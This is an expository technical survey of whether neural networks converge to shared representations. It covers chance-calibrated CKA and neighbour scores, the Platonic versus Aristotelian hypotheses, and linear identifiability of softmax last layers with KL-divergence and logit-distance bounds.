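Huh and colleagues list other limitations. Robotics has no standard way of representing the world yet, and narrow systems, such as one that only keeps a car in its lane, may do better with shortcuts than with a general model of reality. Models may also resemble each other because researchers prefer human-like systems and train them on similar hardware. The result depends on how similarity is scored, too. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, then chose a nearest-neighbour score, reasoning that it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the nearest-neighbour score.

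### How much similarity arises by chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even if their representations are no more alike, because they have wider layers and more of them.

Two tables of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 illustrate the effect of width. Both have n rows, one for each input, and they have d_x and d_y columns respectively. The true covariance between a column of one table and a column of the other is zero, but the covariance measured on n inputs is a random number whose expected square is 1/(n − 1). Linear CKA adds up the squares of these covariances, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. The expected sum over all d_x d_y pairs of columns is d_x d_y/(n − 1).

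CKA divides this sum by a similar quantity for each table on its own. If both tables have d columns, that quantity is about d + d²/(n − 1), and the chance score is about d/(n − 1 + d). Two tables of random numbers with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns therefore have a CKA of about 0.5. In the vision-language comparison, the ratio of width to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. Trained networks concentrate their variance in fewer directions than random numbers do, which lowers the chance score but does not remove it. Gröger and colleagues also prove that if two tables share only part of their signal and the number of inputs stays fixed, their CKA approaches 1 as they become wider.

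Depth affects similarity scores because researchers usually report the score of the best pair of layers. A model with 24 layers and a model with 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers between them. Even if the models are unrelated, some pairs will score higher than others by chance, and the highest of 768 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 50. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected increase from taking the maximum grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. In simulations with random numbers, the highest CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

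Their correction measures the chance level directly, by breaking the link between inputs. It has four steps:

1. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with a random caption. The geometry of each representation stays the same, and only the correspondence is lost.
2. Compute the score for every pair of layers, using the same shuffle for all layers, and keep the maximum, exactly as for the real pairs.
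3. Repeat this many times, 200 in their simulations, and set a threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score s by (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or by 0 if s is below the threshold.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

For mutual nearest neighbours, we can calculate the average chance level without any shuffling. After a shuffle, each of an input's k neighbours in one model is among its k neighbours in the other with probability k/(n − 1), regardless of the models' widths. With the original study's k = 10 and n = 1,024, this gives 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. The score of 0.16 is about 16 times this chance level for a single pair of layers. It means that two models share an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance and ten for identical representations. Taking the best pair of layers raises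 the chance level somewhat, but the agreement is still clearly above chance.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the vision-language comparison with 204 pairs of models. The CKA score rose steadily with the language model's capability before calibration, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation was only 0.45 after calibration. A correlation measures how steady a rise is, so it can be high even if the rise is small. For the Procrustes distance, converted to a similarity, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A comparison of video models with language models showed the same contrast, although only the larger video models had a clear neighbour trend.

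Gröger and colleagues also tested whether distances between nearby inputs match across models, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs. They found no alignment after calibration. So the models were increasingly similar in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. They therefore proposed that networks are converging to shared local neighbourhood relationships, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's account of relations. They regard it as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because two representations with the same geometry have the same neighbours, but the converse need not hold. They found little evidence that the whole geometry converges, but do not claim to have disproved it.

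### Relations versus distances

Unlike CKA, the neighbour score considers only nearby inputs and ignores how large the distances are. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that either difference could explain why the neighbour trend survives calibration and the CKA trend does not. They separated the two differences by comparing relations and distances, each at a local and a global scale.

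You et al. base their global score for relations on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links (1,023 for 1,024 inputs) that appear in both models' trees, whatever their lengths. After calibration, it generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did. Across the 204 pairs of models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. The researchers conclude that agreement on relations extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

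To account for distances, they kept the same shared neighbours and shared links but gave each a weight between 0 and 1. They first divided all distances in each model by a typical large distance, so that overall scale would not matter. If a link has rescaled length a in one model and b in the other, its weight is exp(−|log a − log b|/τ), where τ is now a tolerance, and a smaller τ means that a mismatch lowers the weight more.

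| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link if one length is 10% greater | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores must fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the fall itself proves little. More importantly, the rise with model size also flattened at both the local and global scales. The same happened when You and colleagues measured distances with a different, locally adapted metric, and again in 143 pairs of video and language models. On this evidence, the contrast between relations and distances matters more than the contrast between near and far. Local and global scores diverged mainly when the tolerance was extremely small. At a tolerance of 0.0001, 89.7 percent of the model pairs still agreed locally more than chance would explain, but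 only 40.2 percent did so globally.

However, two copies of the same geometry with a little noise would also fail the test under the strict settings. With a tolerance of 0.01, a 1 percent mismatch reduces a link's weight to 0.37. The results show that models do not share exact distances, but they do not rule out growing agreement on approximate distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the spanning tree reflects less global structure than it appears to. If all distances differ, the tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If it lacked that link, adding it would close a loop, and removing the loop's other link at that input, which is longer, would leave a shorter tree. In the models they compared, nearest-neighbour links made up about 85 percent of each tree and about 88 percent of the links that two trees shared.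 A high correlation between the tree score and the neighbour score is therefore unsurprising.

Only the remaining links, which join groups of inputs, could show agreement on a larger scale. Depending on the layer, 93 or 100 percent of the model pairs shared more of these links than chance would explain. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size. Models therefore seem to arrange the groups in partly the same way, but the evidence that they are converging is weak.

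Shi and colleagues also tested whether one model's distances might be a stretched version of the other's, with the same order but different spacing. This would explain the gap between relations and distances, because neighbours and trees would match perfectly even if CKA were low. They predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with the best increasing curve. The curve explained only about 0.1 percent or less of the discrepancy in the typical pair of models. So the models differ in which pairs of inputs are closer together, not just in the scale of their distances.

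### Can the correction hide convergence?

Shi and colleagues also challenge the evidence against CKA. The chance level of CKA varies between layers and is higher when a layer's variance is spread over more directions. When researchers shuffle the captions and take the maximum over all pairs of layers, the layers with the highest chance level mostly determine the threshold, but these need not be the layers that produced the maximum for the unshuffled captions.

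Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.50 for a small language model and 0.55 for a large one, and the chance level for both pairs is 0.20. If the large model also has a layer with a chance level of 0.40, its threshold will be about 0.40. The calibrated score is then 0.38 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one, so it falls with model size even though the raw score rises. With a threshold of 0.20, the large model's calibrated score would have been 0.44.

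Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models and found that the threshold followed the highest chance level in all of them. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
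| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia was the only family in which the raw score grew faster than the highest chance level, and the only one in which the trend survived. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. The trend was also almost unchanged with a version of CKA whose expected chance score is zero. The shuffling test remains valid for deciding whether a match exceeds chance, but using it to compare the sizes of calibrated scores across models is problematic.

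Whether the whole geometry converges is therefore still an open question, and these results do not settle it in favour of the Platonic hypothesis either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. The researchers predicted that calibrating each pair of layers separately would avoid the problem, but the trend for LLaMA-1 still reversed, to −0.88.

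The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues had capped unusually large activations, which are common in transformers, before measuring distances. When Shi and colleagues left them uncapped, the CKA trend halfway through the BLOOMZ models changed from 0.70 to −1.00, and the neighbour trend, which had survived every calibration, changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Whether larger models in this family converge with vision models can thus depend on how researchers treat a few extreme values.

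### Neighbours among a thousand pictures or fifteen million

A neighbour score also depends on how many inputs the set contains. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be just another vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Back into Plato's Cave* to explain why two models can agree on a small set and disagree on a large one.

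With k kept at 10, the score between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but it means that the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on sets of one million and 15 million. More detailed captions raised the scores between vision and language models, but these scores still fell as the set grew.

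The score stayed stable as the set grew when Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of neighbours compared, at 1 percent of the set's size. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1 percent, so it measured rough agreement, such as whether two pictures show the same kind of thing. The same applies to the "local" neighbourhoods of the Aristotelian hypothesis. On a million pairs, the tendency of better language models to match vision more closely also disappeared with k = 10 and reappeared with k at 1 percent.

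Shi and colleagues confirmed the fall on sets of up to 16,384 pictures. The typical score between vision and language models dropped from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the score between Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds hardly changed. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at least partly to the finer scale of comparison. That explains the lower score, but vision and language models still disagree at that scale, whereas models of the same modality agree. The two groups of researchers disagree less about the data than about whether rough agreement should count as convergence.

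Koepke and colleagues measured how much of the gap between vision and language models comes from poor captions, using photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images. They used another AI model to write captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement, as in the original caption test, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. With the longest captions, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent of that between vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent with RSA, which compares the full order of the distances.

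The two scores differ because most of the agreement lies in a few directions. RSA between vision and language was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions of largest variance in each model, and 0.55 when they kept all directions. Models of the same modality agreed on the other directions, so these were not just noise. Language models represent fine detail consistently with one another, and so do vision models, but the two kinds of model organise it differently.

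Models agree much more closely within a modality than across modalities, so the evidence for a shared geometry is considerably stronger for two language models than for a language model and a vision model. RSA scores between vision models were about 0.95 within one family and 0.82 across two related families. When six language models from different families were given the same captions, their rankings of the distances between images of the same class had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

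It is also unclear whether more capable language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and fitted a line to those from the original study, relating capability to agreement with the vision model DINOv2. When capability was measured by four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the agreement of newer, stronger models less accurately than those models' own average did. It held up partly on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. However, the vision models stayed the same throughout, so agreement may have stopped rising because they did not improve. Nobody has yet tested what happens when language and vision models improve together.

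### What shared neighbours leave undetermined

Representations that are the same up to rotation and overall scale have the same nearest neighbours and spanning trees, but the converse is false. Suppose one network represents lamps at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 by those numbers, and another represents them by 1, 3, 9 and 27. Every lamp has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and both spanning trees join the lamps in order. But the distance between the second and third lamps is twice the distance between the first and second in one network, and three times that distance in the other. So no rotation or other linear map turns one code into the other, even with a shift.

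With more than one dimension, the directions can change as well. Suppose street scenes and kitchen scenes form two groups that are far apart in a network's representation, each with many more than k members. We can rotate the street scenes around the centre of their group without moving the kitchen scenes. Every scene keeps its k nearest neighbours, and the spanning tree stays the same except perhaps for the link between the groups. But the direction that encodes brightness may now be different for streets and kitchens.

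Even if the Aristotelian hypothesis held and the neighbours matched perfectly, two networks would represent the same scenes as similar but would not need to share a coordinate system, even up to rotation. A researcher who found the brightness direction from labelled kitchen scenes could not assume that it also worked for street scenes, and would need further anchors in each group.

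## Why do language models and classifiers fix their last layer only up to a linear map?

Separately trained language models have representations that are much more similar to each other than to those of vision models. A theorem that applies to most language models and many classifiers may explain part of this similarity. Under the theorem, if two such models make exactly the same predictions, an invertible linear map turns the last layer of one into the last layer of the other.

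Such a model turns an input x, for example the text so far, into a vector f(x) of M numbers, the embedding. Every possible output, or label, y has its own vector g(y) of M numbers, the unembedding. In a language model, the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the label's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

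p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Some models also add a constant to each label's logit. The formula covers them if we append a 1 to every embedding and the constant to the label's unembedding.

The probabilities depend on f and g only through their inner products. We can therefore multiply all embeddings by any invertible matrix A, as long as we multiply all unembeddings by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse of its transpose:

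(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y).

We can also add the same vector c to every unembedding. This adds f(x)·c to every logit for the input x, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. So the unembeddings affect the output only through their differences.

### A shear that changes no prediction

Suppose a model classifies the lamp from the earlier examples as "right", "bright" or "neither". Its embedding is (p, b), where p is the lamp's position and b is its brightness. The unembeddings are (1, 0) for "right", (0, 1) for "bright" and (0, 0) for "neither", so the three logits are p, b and 0.

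Now let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which turns (p, b) into (p + b, b). This map is a shear, which turns squares into slanted parallelograms. Here A⁻ᵀ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], so the unembeddings become (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). For the lamp at position 2 with brightness 1, the new embedding is (3, 1), and the logits are 3 − 1 = 2 for "right" and 1 for "bright", as before.

| Lamp (p, b) | Original embedding | Sheared embedding | "Right", in both models | "Bright", in both models | "Neither", in both models |
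|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

In the original model, moving the lamp one step to the right changes the embedding by (1, 0), and making it one step brighter changes it by (0, 1), so the two changes are at 90 degrees. In the sheared model they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are at 45 degrees. The angle between the unembeddings of "right" and "bright" grows from 90 to 135 degrees to compensate, which keeps the predictions the same. Whether two directions in a last layer are perpendicular therefore depends on the model's coordinates, not on its predictions.

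### From equal predictions to a linear map

The algebra so far shows that a model's predictions leave at least this much freedom. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that they leave no more, provided the labels are varied enough. Its proof simplifies earlier ones from nonlinear independent component analysis, the study of how to recover hidden sources from mixed signals. Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), have the same M and the same labels, and their probabilities agree for every label and every input.

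1. Choose a reference label y₀ and another label y₁, and take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so log(p(y₁|x) / p(y₀|x)) = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).
2. The second model gives the same probabilities and therefore the same ratio, so f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y₁) − g′(y₀)). This is one equation, which is not enough to determine the M coordinates of f(x).
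3. Do the same with M labels in place of y₁. Make the M differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) the columns of a square matrix L, and those of the second model the columns of L′. The M equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If L is invertible, multiply both sides by the inverse of Lᵀ. This gives f(x) = Af′(x), with A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ.

L and L′ contain only unembeddings, so A is the same matrix for every input. If A could change with the input, the result would be trivial, because for any two nonzero vectors, some matrix maps the first to the second.

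We still have to show that A is invertible. Roeder and colleagues assume that L′ is invertible too, so A is invertible. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the first model's embeddings f(x) do not all lie in a smaller subspace. We can then choose M inputs whose embeddings are linearly independent and make these embeddings the columns of a matrix N. If the columns of N′ are the second model's embeddings of the same inputs, then N = AN′. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, and N has rank M, so A must also have rank M.

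The same matrix A also determines how the two models' unembeddings are related. Substituting Af′(x) for f(x) in step 2 gives f′(x)·Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every input. Since the vectors f′(x) span the whole space, g(y) − g(y₀) must equal A⁻ᵀ(g′(y) − g′(y₀)). Roeder and colleagues stated this part more loosely, allowing a separate matrix B for the unembeddings and leaving out the constant shift between g(y) and A⁻ᵀg′(y). No matrix can reproduce that shift, because a matrix always sends the zero vector to itself.

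The proof also shows why the remaining freedom is linear. Lᵀf(x) is a list of M logarithms of probability ratios, and these are the same in every model with the same predictions. Each model's last layer is an invertible linear transformation of that list. For the lamp at (2, 1), the logarithms of 0.67/0.09 and 0.24/0.09 are 2 and 1, up to rounding. These match the original embedding because L is the identity matrix in that model. In the sheared model, the first logarithm is the embedding's first coordinate minus its second, and the second logarithm is the second coordinate.

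### When there are too few labels

The requirement that L be invertible is called the diversity condition. It means M differences between unembeddings must be linearly independent, which requires at least M + 1 labels.

The lamp model has M = 2 and three labels, just enough to fix the embedding up to a linear map. If we remove the label "bright", the only log-probability ratio left is that of "right" to "neither", which equals p. The unembedding of "right" is (1, 0), so the second coordinate of the embedding no longer affects any prediction and could contain anything, like the ignored colour coordinate in Sevetlidis's proof. For example, we can replace (p, b) with (p, b²) and every probability stays the same, though no linear map turns b into b² for all lamps.

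*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition. It projects the embeddings onto the subspace that affects the logits, and likewise the unembeddings. If two models make the same predictions, an invertible linear map still relates their projected embeddings, even if the models have different widths. The parts of the embeddings outside the subspace can differ in any way. The dimension of the subspace, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity, is the same for all models with the same predictions. With two labels, the lamp model has an effective complexity of 1, although its embeddings have two coordinates.

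Language models have far more labels than they need. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, 2025) note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only around a thousand embedding coordinates. Image classifiers can easily have too few labels. With ten classes and a last layer of 512 units, a classifier has at most nine independent differences between unembeddings, so at least 503 independent directions of the layer have no effect on its predictions.

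Even with enough labels, diversity fails if all the unembeddings lie in a smaller subspace. Roeder and colleagues consider this unlikely, because training starts from random weights, and random vectors lie exactly in a smaller subspace with probability zero. But they can lie close to one, which makes L nearly singular. Inverting L then turns small differences in log-probabilities into large differences in embeddings. In the conference version of the paper, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) suggest choosing other labels if one column of L is nearly a weighted sum of the others.

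### Which models the theorem covers

The networks that compute f and g can have any depth and architecture. Roeder and colleagues show that the softmax formula fits GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predict the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing ones. It also fits classifiers, where g(y) is a column of the final weight matrix. In contrastive predictive coding, a method for training image models without human labels, the model chooses which of several candidate patches belongs to a given image. The candidate patches act as labels, and g is also a neural network. But word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, falls outside the family because it applies a further nonlinear function to the inner product.

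In some methods that learn a measure of similarity between images, f and g are the same function. The theorem then allows fewer transformations, because the matrix A has to transform embeddings and unembeddings in the same way. This requires A = A⁻ᵀ, which is true only if A is orthogonal. A shear, for example, would change the model's predictions.

The theorem applies only to the layer whose output goes directly into the inner product. Earlier layers affect the logits through nonlinear functions, so the proof does not cover them.

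The two models must also choose between the same labels. Language models from different developers often divide text into different tokens, and Marconato and colleagues only conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens that two vocabularies share. A vision model and a language model usually share neither inputs nor labels, so the theorem cannot explain why their nearest neighbours partly match.

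The proof assumes that the two models make identical predictions, which is a demanding premise. They would if each had learned the true distribution of the data perfectly, but Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why this may be impossible even with ideal training. A fixed M limits which distributions a model can express, and softmax gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, though some sequences never occur in real text. The proof also doesn't cover models whose predictions are only close. If the predictions agree only on some inputs, the linear relation holds only for those.

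The proof uses no facts about what produced the data. The theorem relates one model to another, so it concerns what Nelson and colleagues call statistical rather than structural identifiability. Linking the last layer to the world takes further assumptions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), for example, assumes that a text almost completely determines the concepts behind it. Under that assumption and the diversity condition, f(x) is a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the individual concepts given the text. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that an optimal classifier recovers the latent variables relevant to its classes up to a linear map, but this result depends on how the data arise and on the network's capacity.

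### The original experiments

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach the theorem's ideal case. They began with a simulation that met all the theorem's conditions. They divided points in a plane into 18 classes by angle, then added 20 coordinates of random noise to the inputs to make the task harder. A network with the same architecture as the ones under test generated the labels, so the tested networks could represent the correct function. The embeddings had two coordinates. After about 4,000 training steps, the mean CCA between two networks with different starting weights had reached its maximum.

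Roeder and colleagues then trained small networks by contrastive predictive coding on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 64-dimensional embeddings. CCA between pairs of networks rose during training, and it was higher with more training images and with more hidden units per layer (varied from 64 to 8,192).

Their largest test compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each layer to its 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions of largest variance before applying CCA. The last layers correlated more strongly across models than any of the three earlier layers they tested, and the 2021 version reports a mean correlation approaching 1.0.

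The GPT-2 result fits the theorem but is a weak test of it. The four models have different embedding widths, so the original theorem does not strictly apply to them. Discarding low-variance directions also removes those in which networks usually differ most, and these directions can still affect the probabilities of rare tokens.

The two copies of Pythia-160M that Nelson and colleagues compared have the same width. If they made identical predictions, the best linear map between them would leave no error, but it left some. The best rigid map did almost as well, so these networks differ by less than the theorem allows, possibly because many training methods penalise large weights and so favour small vectors. In the lamp example, the squares of all coordinates in the four embeddings and three unembeddings add up to 22 for the original model and 51 for the sheared one. A penalty on this sum would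 rule out the shear but not a rotation, which leaves the sum unchanged.

### CCA ignores too much, and CKA too little

If two models count as the same when they make equal predictions, neither CCA nor CKA has the right invariance. Suppose a third lamp model keeps the original embeddings but swaps the unembeddings of "right" and "bright". Comparing embeddings with CCA or CKA would give the two models a perfect similarity score, but their predictions differ. For the lamp at position 2 with brightness 1, the third model gives "right" a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.67.

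| Compared with the original model | Sheared model | Model with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Identical | Different |
| CCA of embeddings | 1 | 1 |
| CCA of unembeddings | 1 | 1 |
| CKA of embeddings | 0.80 | 1 |
| CKA of unembeddings | 0.96 | 1 |

CCA cannot distinguish the two cases because it compares embeddings with embeddings and unembeddings with unembeddings, and allows a different linear map for each. The theorem requires that if the embeddings change by A, the differences between unembeddings change by A⁻ᵀ. Exchanging two labels changes the unembeddings but not the embeddings. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives another example of models that have a CCA of 1 for both embeddings and unembeddings but make different predictions. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a measure that computes A from the unembeddings and then checks whether A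 also relates the embeddings. If the labels are diverse enough, this measure is zero exactly when the models' predictions are equal.

CKA ranks the two models in the wrong order, giving a perfect score to the one with different predictions and a lower score to the one with the same predictions. This happens because rotations and reflections don't change CKA, but shears do. The score for a model with the same predictions can be much lower in a wide layer. Suppose a model's embeddings vary equally in all 768 directions. We can stretch the embeddings in one direction and shrink the unembeddings in that direction by the same factor. The predictions stay identical, but as the factor grows, CKA between the old and new embeddings falls towards 1/√768, or about 0.04.

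For last layers, a low CKA is no evidence that two models make different predictions. This does not refute Kornblith and colleagues' case against ignoring every linear map, which rests partly on how networks learn rather than on what they predict. Nielsen and colleagues do not claim that invariance to linear maps is right for every purpose.

The shear can also change which points are nearest neighbours. In the original model, the lamp at (1, 2) is closer to the one at (1, 1) than to the one at (2, 1), but the shear reverses this order. Equal predictions alone therefore cannot explain why trained language models share so many neighbours. Something else in the training or the data must favour similar geometries among the many that predict equally well.

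## Do nearly identical predictions imply nearly identical representations?

Two networks trained separately never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem about the last layer never strictly applies to them. The theorem would still be informative if almost equal predictions guaranteed an almost linear relation between the last layers. They do under some measures of the difference between predictions, but not under the one that training normally minimises.

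The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ. For one input x, it adds up p(y|x) log(p(y|x)/p′(y|x)) over all labels y, where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities. Averaging this sum over inputs gives the divergence between the models, which is zero only if all their predictions agree. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, equals the KL divergence between the data and the model plus a constant. Each term in the KL sum is multiplied by p(y|x), so a label to which both models assign very low probability adds little to the divergence, even if one model's probability is a thousand times the other's.

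### A rearrangement that the KL divergence barely registers

In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues used this weakness to build pairs of models with a KL divergence as small as we like but embeddings that are far from linearly related. In a version with four labels and two coordinates, the original model's unembeddings of "car", "truck", "ship" and "horse" have length ρ and point right, up, left and down. Every picture's embedding has length 1 and points the same way as the unembedding of its correct label. To make the rearranged model, we swap the unembeddings of "ship" and "horse" and move the embeddings of ship and horse pictures along with them.

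No linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. Cars stay at (1, 0) and trucks at (0, 1). The only linear map that keeps both in place is the identity, which would keep ships and horses in place too. No linear map with a constant shift works either.

Yet both models classify every picture correctly and with the same confidence. For a picture of a car, they also assign the same probability to "truck". Only the probabilities of the other two labels differ. The original model gives "horse" e^ρ times the probability of "ship", and the rearranged model does the reverse. This ratio grows with ρ, but both probabilities shrink, and the KL divergence shrinks with them.

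| Length ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Mean CCA of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 0.0011 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 0.5 |

Nielsen and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any number of coordinates M, as long as there are at least M + 1 labels. In their simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18, while the mean CCA never exceeded 0.001.

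Training can push models towards this situation. If every input has only one correct label, a model that already classifies correctly can always lower its loss by lengthening its unembeddings. Two models can therefore come arbitrarily close to zero loss without any linear relation between their embeddings. In text, several tokens may be reasonable continuations, but only a few of the 50,000 or so are plausible at any point, so two language models can give all the others different probabilities with almost no increase in loss.

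Nielsen and colleagues looked for such rearrangements in image classifiers they trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with only two coordinates in the last layer. Pictures of each class formed a cluster. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but others changed places. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. These two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean CCA between their embeddings was only 0.55.

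This experiment confirms that retraining can rearrange the clusters, but it doesn't show that this happens when predictions are nearly identical, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, almost as large as their test losses. The result also depends on the last layer having only two coordinates. With nine or more, a linear map with a shift can generally rearrange ten cluster centres in any way, so rearranging the centres alone would not break the linear relation. Language models are more like the two-coordinate classifiers in this respect, since they have many more tokens than coordinates.

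Wider networks seem less prone to the problem. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to divide points in a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes by angle, with 20 random starts for each of five widths from 16 to 256 units. They kept only networks above 90 percent accuracy, which for six classes left 16 of the 20 narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest. As width increased, both the predictions and the two-coordinate embeddings became more similar across runs, and the similarity varied less from pair to pair. The theorem doesn't explain this trend, because networks of every width could in principle have ended up with rearranged clusters, so something in the training of wide networks must favour similar solutions.

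### A distance that counts every label

Closeness in predictions guarantees similar representations only if the measure of closeness accounts for differences on unlikely labels. The 2025 paper proposed a distance based on how much the models' log-probabilities vary relative to each other across inputs and labels. If this distance is ε, the dissimilarity between the representations, measured from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates in the representation. With two coordinates, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. With 1,000 coordinates, ε would have to be below 0.0005.

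In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues replaced it with the simpler logit distance. For each input, we subtract each model's average logit from all of its logits, which leaves its predictions unchanged. We then sum the squared differences between the two models' logits over all labels, average over inputs and take the square root. Every label has the same weight, however improbable. In the four-label example, the logit distance is √2 times ρ, so it rises from 4.2 to 17.0 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

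The logit distance d_logit puts a floor under the similarity of the embeddings:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (Mμ).

Here μ is the smallest variance of one model's logits among the directions in which they can vary. If the squared logit distance is 1 percent of Mμ, the mean CCA is at least 0.99. In the four-label example, μ equals ρ², so the bound is 0 for every ρ, which is consistent with the actual mean CCA of 0.5. Lengthening the unembeddings no longer creates a false impression of closeness.

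If the logits hardly vary in even one of the M directions, μ is tiny and this bound is uninformative for every direction. A more detailed version treats the directions separately, so it guarantees high correlations in directions where the logits vary a lot, even if the models disagree in directions where the logits vary little. It also covers models with different numbers of coordinates.

### How small would the KL divergence have to be?

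A small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence, because d_logit² is at least twice d_KL. The reverse holds only if no probability comes too close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if both models give every label a probability of at least τ for every input, and τ is below 1/3, then

d_logit² ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) d_KL.

This closes the gap in theory, since two such models with a small enough KL divergence must have almost linearly related embeddings. But the factor in front of d_KL is very large for a language model. Probabilities add up to 1, so with 50,000 tokens the smallest cannot exceed 1/50,000, or 0.00002. The logarithm of 0.00002 is about −10.8, and its square is about 117, so even at that limit the factor is 4 × 117 / 0.00002, or about 23 million.

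Even that is unrealistically low, because τ reaches 0.00002 only if the model always gives every token the same probability. If the least likely token has a probability of one in ten billion, the factor is about 21 trillion. For two models with a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound then allows the typical logit to differ by about 650. Even without the theorem, we know that the logs of two probabilities between one in ten billion and 1 differ by at most about 23.

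The factor has to grow roughly as 1/τ, so a better proof could improve only its logarithmic part. To see why, suppose there are only two labels, and one model gives the rarer label a probability of 0.00004 while the other gives it 0.00002. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.69, which contributes 0.48 to the squared difference, but the KL divergence is less than 0.00003.

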